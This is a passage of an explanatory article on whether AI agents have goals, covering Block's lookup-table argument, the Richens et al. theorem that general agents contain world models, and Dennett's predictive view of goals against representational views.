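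The table grows even faster if the right response depends on everything that has happened so far. With m possible inputs at each of n steps, there are mⁿ possible histories. If a person can choose from 1,000 remarks at each turn, the table needs 10³⁰ entries for a ten-turn conversation and 10⁸¹ for a 27-turn one, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated the physical limits more carefully, including the time a machine needs to retrieve an answer from a very large memory. According to Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a memorizing machine could keep up a conversation for no more than a few seconds.

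A smaller table might still pass a short test by luck. Suppose a robot's table covers half of the possible patterns of blocked corridors. If an observer picks ten patterns at random, the robot's chance of getting through all of them is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Varied tests can therefore make a simple table a very unlikely explanation for the robot's success. They are less effective at ruling out a program that combines stored answers with a few general rules, because such a program needs far fewer entries.

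Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. If it is, intelligence can't simply be the capacity to behave sensibly, and the same reasoning applies to goals. A reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, puts the fault in the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Block accepts that Martians whose minds work very differently from ours could be intelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour, such as looking up answers, don't count as intelligence.

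### Must a capable agent contain a model of its surroundings?

A robot that plans its route through a building needs some model of the building. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that succeeds at enough different tasks must contain a model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to have one.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, whose rules don't change over time. The agent sees the current state and chooses without randomness. Someone gives it a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*. For goals up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

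The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose a door opens with a fixed probability each time the agent pushes it. A researcher tells the agent to do one of two things: take action A first and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or take action B first and then have it open more than k times. A good agent chooses the more likely option. If the door opens 70% of the time, the agent will choose B when k is 50 and A when k is 90, switching at about 70. By varying k, the researcher can estimate the probability from the agent's first actions, without watching the door.

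Richens and colleagues show that an estimate P̂ of the true probability P has an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a door with P = 0.7 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.02 for goals of depth 1,001. Even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9), the error is at most 0.07 at depth 1,001.

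An experiment also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model, and the model's average error fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between A and B has at least half the best possible chance of success, even if it has learned nothing about the door. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. The paper also covers agents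 that can't see the whole state, and proves a version that requires success at far fewer goals.

The main limit for goal attribution is that "containing a model" has a weak meaning in this theorem. The theorem shows that someone could calculate the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. If a look-up table gave good enough responses for all the required goals, a researcher could extract a model from its entries, even though the machine only looked them up. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes how ambiguous the term "world model" has become, and that on some uses even a policy for choosing actions implicitly contains one.

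The theorem also assumes that someone else gives the agent its goals. It shows what the agent must have learned about its surroundings to reach those goals, but not whether the agent has a goal of its own.

### Is successful prediction enough?

On Dennett's view, a system has a goal if people can predict its behaviour well by treating it as having one. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people predict how bears will respond to a warmer climate, whatever happens in their brains.

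Other philosophers think that a goal has to be something inside the system that helps to cause its behaviour. Okasha's requirement of an inner representation is one version of this view, and theories on which beliefs and desires cause actions are another. Rajcic and Søgaard explain that these theories treat a reason for acting as part of the agent, whereas Dennett treats it as the best explanation that someone can give. On Dennett's view, several explanations may be equally good. Unlike Bedau's view, neither view requires the outcome to be good for anyone.

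The two views disagree about whether the delivery robot with the enormous lookup table has a goal. An observer can predict where it will go by assuming that it wants to reach Room 12, just as with a robot that plans. If prediction is all that matters, both robots have the same goal, but if a goal requires an inner representation that guides the search for a route, only the planning robot has one.

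An advantage of Dennett's view is that it doesn't require goals to take the same form in every system. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice by El-Gaby and others, in which brain activity tracked how far the animals had got in a task. They take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it. A defender of representation could answer that tracking progress towards a goal is one way of representing it.

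Having the right sort of program is not enough to give a system a goal either. Nagel pointed out that evolution has programmed the knee-jerk reflex into people, but hardly anyone would say that the reflex pursues a goal.

A technician who can open the robot can also test whether one small internal change redirects all its routes. If it does, that is good evidence that the robot represents its destination. A planning robot may store its destination as a single number. If the technician changes that number from 12 to 30, the robot should head for Room 30 from any starting point and find its way round whatever is blocked. To redirect the robot with the table for 20 corridors, the technician might have to rewrite a million entries.

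This difference matters even to someone who cares only about prediction. If builders add a new wing and update the map, the planning robot can start using the new corridors at once. The other robot's table has no entries for them, so we can't use the goal that explained its earlier behaviour to predict what it will do there.
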